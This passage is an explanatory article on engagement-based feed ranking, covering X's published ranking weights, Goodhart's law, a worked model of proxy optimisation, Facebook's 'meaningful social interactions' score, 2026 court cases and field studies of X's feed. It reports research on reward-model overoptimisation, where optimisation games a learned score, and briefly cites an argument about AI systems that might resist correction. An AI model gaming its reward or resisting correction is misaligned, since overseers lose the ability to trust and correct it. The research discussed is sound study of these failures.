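# Engagement targets, AI tools and harmful content on social media

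## How feeds are ranked and how a proxy fails

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X hold far more posts than anyone could read, so software selects and orders a small number for each visit. Large platforms do this mostly by predicted engagement, meaning user actions that a company can record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of something harder to measure, such as whether people are glad they saw a post. A proxy can fail. For example, posts that start quarrels also collect replies, so a system that optimises strongly for replies may end up favouring quarrels. This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law.

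Concern about engagement targets began with feeds ranked by conventional machine learning. Companies have since started to use language models (AI models that learn from text and can write, classify and follow instructions) to rank posts, redesign the ranking software, moderate content and talk to users. Users also publish posts written by these models. Any of these uses could make an engagement target do more damage, make it do damage sooner, make no difference, or help to repair the target. Telling which has happened requires knowing how a feed works, what would count as a failure, and for whom.

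### From a pool of posts to a score

*Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) defines a recommender system as the system that chooses which items appear in a user's feed and in what order. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. According to the documentation it released in May (X, 2026), the "For You" feed starts with two pools of candidate posts. One holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other comes from a search across the whole platform. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts containing muted words and posts by blocked authors.

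The remaining posts go to the ranker, the model that scores them. It does not produce a single estimate of relevance. For each post it predicts the probability that this particular user will like it, reply, repost, click, linger, follow the author, and so on, and also the probability that the user will mute, block or report. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of action i and wᵢ is a weight that the company chooses. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. The system adjusts the scores, for example by lowering them for repeated posts by one author, and then sorts posts by score. A final filter removes content such as spam and gore.

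The model learns the probability of each action from users' behaviour, and people at the company decide how much each action is worth. They revise these weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted when Twitter first published its formula in 2023. The weights in Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score became the best-known example of how much these weights can matter.

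X added its working weights in August 2026. An unsigned walk-through of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions per post and gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Its author used AI to trace the code, so the details deserve some caution, but Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), also finds that copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like.

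These weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large for a small probability to affect the score noticeably.

Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a holiday photo, a 2 per cent chance of replying to it and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it. The photo's score on these three terms is 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.023, or about 0.13. A jab at a rival football club has a 4 per cent chance of a like, a 5 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.03 per cent chance of a report, so it scores 0.02 + 0.25 − 0.07, or about 0.20. The jab ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it and three times as likely to report it. The photo would rank higher only if the jab's chance of a report passed about 0.06 per cent.

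Until recently, engineers also defined by hand the features that X's ranker used. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that the 2023 version had hundreds of them, such as whether a post contained an image. The current ranker, a neural network that X adapted from xAI's language model Grok, uses the user's engagement history instead. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a critique from a German media research institute, objects that any lean towards inflammatory material would now be inside the trained model, where a reader of the code cannot see it. The critique does not establish that such a lean exists, and finding out would require experiments on the ranker's output.

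Companies constantly run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a changed version of the platform and compare them with everyone else. According to Knott and colleagues, companies use these tests primarily to measure engagement. The proxy therefore determines both which posts a user sees and which version of the ranker the company keeps. The ranker also learns from behaviour that its own earlier rankings helped to produce, which creates a feedback loop.

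### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces it to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

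For a feed, "pressure" means how hard the system searches for a high score, for instance how many posts or designs it considers before choosing one. In a 2018 paper that most later work follows, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways such pressure can make a measure diverge from its goal.

*Regressional* failure requires only that the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be good, but not as good as their height suggests. Likewise, the post with the highest predicted engagement out of a thousand ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the model happened to score it too high.

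*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which it correlated with the goal. Ten comments under a post usually mean that some friends enjoyed it, but ten thousand may well mean that people are arguing. A ranker trained on ordinary posts has little basis for distinguishing the two cases.

*Causal* failure occurs when a proxy and a goal are correlated without one causing the other. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) makes the general point that intervening on one may then leave the other unchanged. Suppose that people who comment a lot are also the most content with a platform, because having many friends there leads to both. The company can raise the number of comments by showing everyone provocative posts from strangers, but this doesn't give users more friends, so it may not make them more content.

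*Adversarial* failure involves other people with aims of their own. A page owner who discovers that replies count for ten times as much as likes can end every post with a question designed to annoy. The Knight Institute pointed out the risk of gaming when Twitter published its weights in 2023. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that in August 2026 X withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules because, it said, bad actors could use them to get around those rules.

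Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how AI evaluations go wrong, that the four kinds of failure are candidate explanations, and that each needs evidence of its own mechanism. A feed that looks bad is not enough to establish any of them. In a regressional failure, the top posts would please users less than the model predicted. In an extremal failure, the relation between engagement and satisfaction would bend when plotted over the whole range. A causal failure would appear in an A/B test that changes engagement but not satisfaction. An adversarial failure would show in people writing their posts differently after the ranking weights changed.

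### Whose goal engagement stands in for

All this assumes that engagement is a proxy for something else, and people who complain about feeds do not always have the same thing in mind. It could be the user's considered preference, meaning what they would choose on reflection rather than what holds their attention late at night. It could be the company's long-term interest, which includes whether users are still there in three years and whether advertisers want to appear next to the posts. Or it could be the public's interest, which includes that of people who have never opened the app, such as the target of a false rumour.

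These goals can easily conflict. A viewer may enjoy a cruel and very funny video about a private person and still approve of it the next day. The company sells its advertising, and only the person in the video loses. In this case, engagement accurately reflects the viewer's preference. But when a post makes a user angry and miserable for an hour, engagement is a misleading sign of what the user wants, and perhaps of whether the user will come back.

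Whether the damage counts as a proxy failure depends on the company's aim. If managers want satisfied users, and use engagement because satisfaction is hard to observe, then a feed full of quarrels is a proxy failure, because the system missed its builders' goal. If they want engagement itself, because they sell attention, then the ranker delivered what they asked for. In that case the damage is an externality, meaning harm to people whose interests the optimiser's goal does not include, like smoke from a factory that meets its production plan. Goodhart's law in the strict sense does not cover that case.

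Proxy failures and externalities also need different remedies. Better measurement can fix a proxy failure, and the company has its own reasons to pay for it. An externality persists however good the measurement is, until law, liability, advertisers or a change in the company's own values gives it a reason to act.

Outsiders can rarely tell which of the two is happening, and most real cases are probably a mixture. Some evidence suggests that at least part of the trouble is proxy failure. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a day-long workshop on ranking by signals other than engagement, attended by 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. The participants believed that these signals have much unrealised potential and can improve outcomes for both platforms and society. They also named obstacles, including the quantity and quality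 of the data. This is the judgement of practitioners seeking consensus, not a measurement, but people who had built these systems thought companies could get more of what they wanted than engagement was already giving them.

### When choosing harder does harm

How much damage pressure does depends on quantities that one can write down. The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers.

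Let every post have two properties. V is its value to the user and H is its provocation. Both vary from post to post independently, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around 0. Engagement responds to both:

U = V + H

Welfare, for whichever of the three goals one has in mind, counts value as good and provocation as bad, with c setting how bad:

W = V − cH

The system sees only U and shows the post with the highest U. How good will that post be? A high U came partly from V and partly from H, and for normal variables the expected split follows their variances (Var, the usual measure of spread). On average a share Var V / (Var V + Var H) of U is value and the rest is provocation. Putting both shares into the formula for W gives the expected welfare of a post with engagement U:

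E[W given U] = U × (Var V − c Var H) / (Var V + Var H)

The sign of the numerator determines whether posts with more engagement are better or worse on average. They are better if c is smaller than Var V / Var H, and worse if c is larger. In the table, c = 2, Var V = 1, and the system chooses the highest-scoring post out of 10, 100 or 1,000. Provocation varies as much as value in one version (Var H = 1) and much less in the other (Var H = 0.25).

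| Posts to choose from | Engagement, Var H = 1 | Welfare, Var H = 1 | Engagement, Var H = 0.25 | Welfare, Var H = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | −1.09 | 1.72 | +0.69 |
| 100 | 3.55 | −1.77 | 2.80 | +1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | −2.29 | 3.62 | +1.45 |

A post picked at random would score 0 in every column. Choosing from more posts raises engagement in both versions, but welfare falls in one and rises in the other. A manager who watches only engagement would see success in both. In this example, choosing from more posts does harm only if provocation varies enough, and hurts enough, to outweigh value among the high-scoring posts.

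c also depends on whose welfare is considered. Keep Var H at 1 and suppose that each unit of provocation reduces the reader's welfare by half a unit (c = 0.5) and the public's by two (c = 2). The highest-scoring post out of 1,000 is then worth about +1.15 to the reader and −2.29 to the public, so the same ranking choice can benefit a feed's users while harming everyone else.

### A proxy that works and then stops

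Proxies are usually said to fail through over-optimisation, where raising the proxy serves the real goal up to a point and then harms it. The model is too simple to show this because it is linear. Either every increase in pressure helps or every increase hurts, and where it hurts, engagement was a bad guide from the beginning.

Ordinary random error does not produce that turn. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy equals the goal plus independent normal noise. Selecting for a higher proxy score then improves the goal by less than the score suggests, but never makes it worse. Error with a heavier tail can change this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the proxy as the goal plus an error, but the error follows a power law, in which enormous values are rare but not negligible, and its tail is heavier than the goal's. The proxy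 and the goal are then negatively correlated among the very highest scores. This result may be relevant to feeds, because a few posts draw far more attention than the rest. But the condition concerns the distribution of the error, not of attention, so the error would have to be measured to know whether the result applies.

The best-known demonstration of a peak comes from a 2022 study of language models. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which has learned from human comparisons to score answers. Gao and colleagues tested what happens when answers are optimised heavily for that score. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model of 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimised answers against the smaller models while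 tracking the large model's scores.

Their simplest method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, which is just what the system in the table does with posts. The true score rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The curve fitted the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in true score, d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak lies at d = α/2β. The three researchers settled on the formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the fit was a real prediction. Reinforcement learning, in which the model itself changes step by step, gave a similar rise and fall with a somewhat different formula. Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores.

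Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. In their example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so a reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

Later work supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that much the same curve fits language models that developers train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true score and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best true score achievable with a given amount of data grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a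 thousand comparisons to a million multiplies that square root by about 1.4.

None of these experiments involved a feed or a user, and feeds differ from them in two important ways. First, Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a learned score and the labels it learned from. They note that their set-up leaves out a further gap, between the labels and what people really want. In a feed that further gap is the main one, because the "labels" are clicks and replies. Second, they calculated that retraining the reward model on new judgements at intervals lessens the decline. Platforms also retrain, but on new engagement, which makes the ranker better at predicting replies without showing whether those replies were worth having.

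It is hard to say beforehand where a feed's turning point lies. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate a proxy's breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation. Their argument concerns systems that might resist correction. A platform has an easier task because it can survey its users, keep a group of them on an older version of the feed and compare the results. If it checks, it can find out afterwards that it went too far, though it may not be able to undo the damage.

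### What it would mean for AI to accelerate the failure

"AI makes this worse" can refer to at least four different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The most obvious effect of AI tools is more options per week. AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can write and test changes to a ranker faster than engineers can. In the table, more options bring diminishing returns, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises engagement by less than a third. But suppose a team tests 100 changes to its ranker, keeps the winner and builds on it, repeats this for ten rounds in total, and the effects simply add up. With Var H = 1, the expected welfare is then about −17.7, against −2.29 for a single choice among the same 1,000 changes. Real gains would not add up so fully, since later rounds usually find less. Still, the number of rounds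 a company completes in a year probably matters more than the number of variants in each. With Var H = 0.25, the same ten rounds give +11.2, so a faster search also speeds up improvement when the proxy is sound.

AI tools may also supply new kinds of options, such as a ranking design that no engineer would have thought of or a post in a style that no human author has tried. This widens the spread of options and may take the search beyond the range where anyone has checked that engagement and welfare go together. Extremal failure then becomes more likely even if the number of options stays the same.

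Separately, if the number of proposals grows without more reviewers, each proposed change may get less human review, or none. An engineer who reads a change may reject it because it obviously rewards bait, whatever the test results show. The engineer acts as a second filter by judging H directly.

Finally, each unit of engagement gained may bring more harm. The slope of the model's formula measures this. With Var V = Var H = 1 and c = 2, one more unit of engagement lowers welfare by half a unit. If a tool that writes provocative posts raises Var H to 4, the loss grows to 1.4 units. A faster search, by contrast, leaves the slope unchanged and only reaches the same bad outcome sooner. The slope can also move the other way. A tool that could estimate H for each post, and subtract it with the right weight, would turn the ranking by U into a ranking by W.

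## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score

During 2017, people on Facebook commented, liked and reshared less. They had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and the company's attempts to reverse this had failed. Staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether, according to Hagey and Horwitz's September 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US authorities that year.

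Facebook's teams never found the cause of the decline in engagement, though they suspected that video and other professionally made material was part of it. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour contact with friends and family. He presented this as a sacrifice, saying that people would spend less time on Facebook but that the time would do them more good. Internally, staff gave the fall in engagement as a second reason. An employee linked the two reasons in a training video, saying that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. The reasons conflicted later, when managers had to choose between a calmer feed and a higher score.

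### How Facebook chose the weights

The new target was a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a weighted sum of the actions people take in response to a post. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents, Facebook settled on the goal in November 2017 and had only a little over a month to decide how much each action should count.

Facebook staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The team also looked at experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how many more posts people would write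 as a result.

The survey asked users what they found meaningful, while the experiments showed which feedback kept them posting. Facebook wanted to stop a decline in posting, and an angry reply may keep people posting as well as a kind one. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, told Metz that the document did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

The weights for the first half of 2018 were as follows.

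| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 in Metz, 30 in Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two news reports differ only on the RSVP. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so an insult such as "you are a complete idiot" would have earned as many points as 30 likes. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for how close the users were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

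Two hypothetical posts show how the score works before accounting for closeness. Post A, a wedding photo, is likely to draw 200 likes and 2 long comments, which makes 200 + 60 = 260 points. Post B, about a divisive news story, is likely to draw 40 likes, 30 angry reactions and 8 long comments, which makes 40 + 150 + 240 = 430 points. B wins with a fifth of the likes. If angry reactions count for nothing, B still wins with 280 points, 240 of them from comments, so removing that one bad signal does not fix the score. The wedding photo would then come out ahead only if the weight of a long comment fell from 30 to below about 27.

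The closeness factor should have limited the points a post earned from arguments between strangers. If strangers did all the arguing under B, its score would fall from 430 to 129. But reshares probably weakened that protection, because when someone reshares the news story and their family argues under it, the argument is between people who know each other. Facebook's data scientists came to see reshares as a central problem, and wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

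Being Facebook friends may also have been a weaker sign of closeness than the word "friend" suggests. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe an employee's presentation from May 2018. The employee argued that because a good ranker hides posts from friends the user has little in common with, accepting a friend request has little downside and so comes to mean less. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

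### More interaction and worse feeds

By Facebook's own measures, the change worked at first. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Researchers also found that material from close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. The two news reports differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz, citing a note from November 2019, writes that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook.

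Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. If the aim was to make visits more valuable, at least one direct measure of that value was falling while the score rose.

The score did not serve Facebook's own interests in every country either. By April 2018 it was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook each day on Android phones. By the end of September Facebook had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits and that ranking public content was a better way to increase them.

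### Publishers and parties adapt

Before the launch, an employee asked on an internal message board whether counting emoji reactions five times as much as likes would favour controversial posts, according to an October 2021 news report relayed by the Brazilian newsletter Canal Meio. The employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, whereas one about a political figure punching another would get angry faces and so be distributed more widely. Colleagues replied that this was possible and that the company was working hard not to promote "engagement bait".

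In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones going viral. One of them, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Posts about self-care and animals had trouble spreading. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind.

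Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But Facebook checked part of his complaint. In November 2018 a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, then looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is a correlation, and a story that makes people angry may attract clicks for other reasons. Still, a publisher watching its own numbers would have learned that hostile comments went with more clicks.

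Political parties also told Facebook that the new ranking favoured negative posts. In an internal report of April 2019, two researchers recorded one Polish party's estimate that the ranking had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they had tried to avoid such attacks but eventually used them because they worked. Researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Several parties worried about the long-term effect on democracy, even though they had adopted these tactics themselves.

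This is fairly good evidence of adversarial failure, because the parties were describing their own unflattering conduct. But a party that campaigns nastily has reason to blame an algorithm, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate rather than a count of posts. The firm Constella Intelligence counted insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and found a 43 per cent rise over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Those clashes could account for much of the rise.

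### Taking the anger out

Facebook changed the weights of the emoji reactions in stages. By December 2019 a reaction counted as four likes instead of five, and in January 2020 the company decided to lower all the reactions equally again. One researcher said Facebook was wary of valuing some emotions above others. The angry reaction later dropped to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 Facebook approved lowering it to zero. "Love" and "care" now counted for 2 points and the remaining emojis for 1. Staff had also considered 0.5 for the angry reaction, and discussed with the communications department which figure would be easier to defend in public.

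An internal Facebook study in November 2019 found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content than on other posts about politics and health. Data scientists later found that once the angry reaction no longer counted, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active on Facebook, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) account of the Washington Post's reporting.

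The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the press had made too much of the angry face. Facebook had given every reaction the same extra weight, and people used "love" some 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to push posts up the feed. This is right about total points, but ranking depends on differences between posts. A reaction that is rare overall can still decide the order of political posts if it is concentrated on them. The drop in misinformation after Facebook removed the weight on "angry" suggests that it was. Its rarity may also explain why removing the weight did not reduce activity. If so, doing the same for comments, which carried far more points, would be more likely to reduce it.

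The "haha" reaction shows the limits of adjusting weights one by one. In July 2020 researchers reported that the more hahas a political post received, the less its viewers considered it trustworthy, important or good for their community. Haha was nevertheless the most common reaction to political posts, and it still raised a post's score under the September weights. Laughter is a good sign under a joke, so one weight for all subjects cannot be right for both jokes and political posts.

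Facebook could demote a post that its systems classified as probably harmful by halving the post's score. Most such posts then ranked too low for users to see them, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top of a feed.

### Dropping signals for politics and health

A broader correction was to stop using some engagement signals for certain subjects. Facebook's staff concentrated on "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that raised a post's rank if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. This favoured material that spread easily among people with no connection to its author. In early tests, reducing this part of the formula for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020.

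There was a reason to restrict it to these subjects. A long comment under a friend's wedding photo is usually the sort of contact that Facebook said it wanted, so ignoring comments everywhere would discard useful information along with the misleading kind. Under a post about vaccines, a comment is much weaker evidence that the reader was glad to see the post. In the earlier example, B loses its lead if neither angry reactions nor comments count, because it keeps only 40 points against A's 200. The drawbacks are that a useful political discussion also loses its advantage and that software must first identify which posts are political.

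Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects and more countries. In an April 2020 memo she reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By this point the failure looks less like an honest mistake in measurement, because managers knew about the side effects and had a partial remedy, but made its use depend on the same score that had caused the problem.

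In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

### Facebook's defence and the limits of the documents

Facebook answered that the press had exaggerated the change. A spokeswoman told Metz that it was not a "sea change", because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account. The company said it had done substantial research and tested three versions on some users before the launch. Another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the aim was still to favour posts that start interactions between family and friends, and that Facebook kept updating the formula. In response to the larger charge, a third spokesperson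 said that divisions in society had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

Much of this is fair. Facebook ranked by engagement before 2018, and it did revise the weights. But the dispute is about how heavily each signal counted, which can change even when the signals stay the same. The tests also offer limited reassurance, because a short test on some users can show whether they comment more, but not what BuzzFeed or a Polish party will post a year later, after learning what the new ranking favours.

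The documents have serious limits as evidence. They are a selection, mostly of notes by individual employees, and Facebook's lawyers and senior managers may have seen other material. Gizmodo's public collection, which Cameron and colleagues describe, leaves out two parts of a series explaining the score because they contain sensitive information. A memo can establish that a researcher warned of a problem on a certain date, and sometimes what an internal test found, but establishing how much the score increased anger on Facebook would require a comparison with a Facebook that never adopted it. Effects on politics are even harder to establish, because parties and publishers also influence people who don't use the platform.

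Haugen went further, alleging in CBS News' *Whistleblower* that the 2018 change was the root of Facebook's problem. Gizmodo Australia reports that her lawyers also alleged, in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that Zuckerberg had misled investors about the change.

### Verdicts, settlements and allegations in 2026

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Facebook's parent company, Meta, and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who had used their services compulsively since childhood. The jurors decided that both companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew that the design was dangerous and failed to warn of the risks (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). The plaintiff had blamed recommendation algorithms, autoplaying videos and constant notifications (The Free Press Journal, *Meta & YouTube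 Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). The jury awarded her $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent.

The jury's verdict against Meta and Google concerns engagement-based design and bears only indirectly on the 2018 score. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes it as the first time a jury has treated social media apps as defective products. The plaintiff's lawyers chose to base the case on how the services worked instead of on the content she saw, so the jurors did not have to decide whether ranking by engagement spreads angry or false posts. The verdict applies to one person's case and does not bind the courts hearing more than 1,500 similar ones. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction'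 Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed.

In a much larger case, more than two dozen states told a federal jury in California in August that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to mental health and put profit before safety to hook children, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. Meta settled on 26 August, before a verdict, and agreed to add child-safety measures. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) puts the sum at up to $16.8 billion, and Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* puts it at $18 billion. The size of the payment suggests that Meta took the risk of losing seriously,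 but the states' claims about its motives remain allegations.

New Mexico, which did not join the settlement, won two cases of its own. In March a jury found that Meta had broken consumer protection law and failed to protect children from sexual predators. In September another jury found that Facebook had deceived users, mainly about the privacy of their data, and in October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion. Meta says it will appeal.

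The September verdict addresses harmful content only in relation to what Facebook told the public about it. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reports that the state failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing such content. Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that the jury found that Facebook made misleading statements about whether it profits from misinformation or hate speech. The two reports are compatible because removing content and profiting from it are separate matters. Neither finding establishes how the ranking system treated such posts.

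The most direct recent claim about ranking comes from former employees. More than a dozen social media insiders spoke to the BBC for an investigation published in March 2026 and carried by MyJoyOnline. One engineer said senior managers at Meta had told him to let more borderline content (posts that come close to breaking the rules) into users' feeds to compete with TikTok. He recalled being told this was because the share price was down. Meta denies that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain, according to Ground News' *TikTok and Meta risked safety to win algorithm arms race, whistleblowers say*. If the engineer is right, managers knowingly accepted the harm, which would make it an externality rather than a proxy failure. So far this rests on his own account, given under the name "Tim".

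## Field experiments on X, Facebook and YouTube feeds

Facebook's leaked documents could not show how ranking posts differently would have affected users. Researchers outside the platforms have studied this by comparing two versions of one person's feed, or by changing the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers. They have measured exposure (which posts reach people), behaviour (what people then do) and beliefs (what people think about politics and about each other). An effect on one of these does not imply an effect on the others, since people can scroll past the insults that fill their feeds, or quarrel online for months without changing their minds.

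### Stated values and the For You feed

X offers a ranked "For You" feed and a "Following" feed of posts from accounts that the user has chosen. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 US users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants installed a browser extension that collected both feeds. They also answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, from a scheme that psychologists use across cultures. The researchers then used a language model, which they had trained on human judgements, to label the values each post expressed.

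In the main analysis, the researchers examined which posts from accounts that participants followed were more likely to be promoted by the For You feed. They ranked the 19 values by importance to each participant and compared that ranking with the values in the posts. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation for all posts from followed accounts was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their outlook. For the values that the feed promoted, it was −0.15. The feed promoted posts about obeying rules, the security of society and tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature.

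A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it differed widely by party, at −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans. When the team repeated the study under a plan registered in advance, the correlations were −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore fairly solid for Democrats and very weak for Republicans. The paper also appears to use one promotion figure per value for the whole sample. If so, the result may reflect a general tilt on X towards posts about order and tradition more than a failure to match each user's values. The study measures only the gap between a feed and its readers' values. It doesn't measure harm, and a post about tradition is not in itself harmful.

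Epstein and colleagues trace the gap to replies. Participants mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with. Likes correlated with participants' own values at 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans, and reposts at 0.41 and 0.28. Replies had almost no correlation with those values, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans.

Suppose a user who cares about nature sees a post mocking a climate law and replies that the post is nonsense. X logs the reply, and its ranker then predicts that this user is more likely to reply to similar posts. The user is shown more of them and replies more. A predictor trained only on whether a reply happened does not distinguish agreement from disgust. The weights that Twitter published in 2023 made this worse, because a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

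Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) summarises the study as finding that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. The data do not support so broad a claim, because replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, and the likes and reposts that made up the rest leaned towards agreement. The data better support the narrower claim that replies, which were rare but carried a large weight, leaned towards disagreement or at least showed no clear leaning.

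Even the claim that Democrats argue with posts and Republicans don't is based on little data. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people in the 24 hours after collecting the feeds. Only about 65 of these (6.8 per cent) were replies, divided between the two parties. They say their findings are consistent with the explanation, but it has yet to be tested causally.

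Some support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger) and that the company knew it. Bier said X had recently multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. He gave no data. The multiplier resembles the closeness factor in Facebook's 2018 score.

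### Asking readers about each tweet

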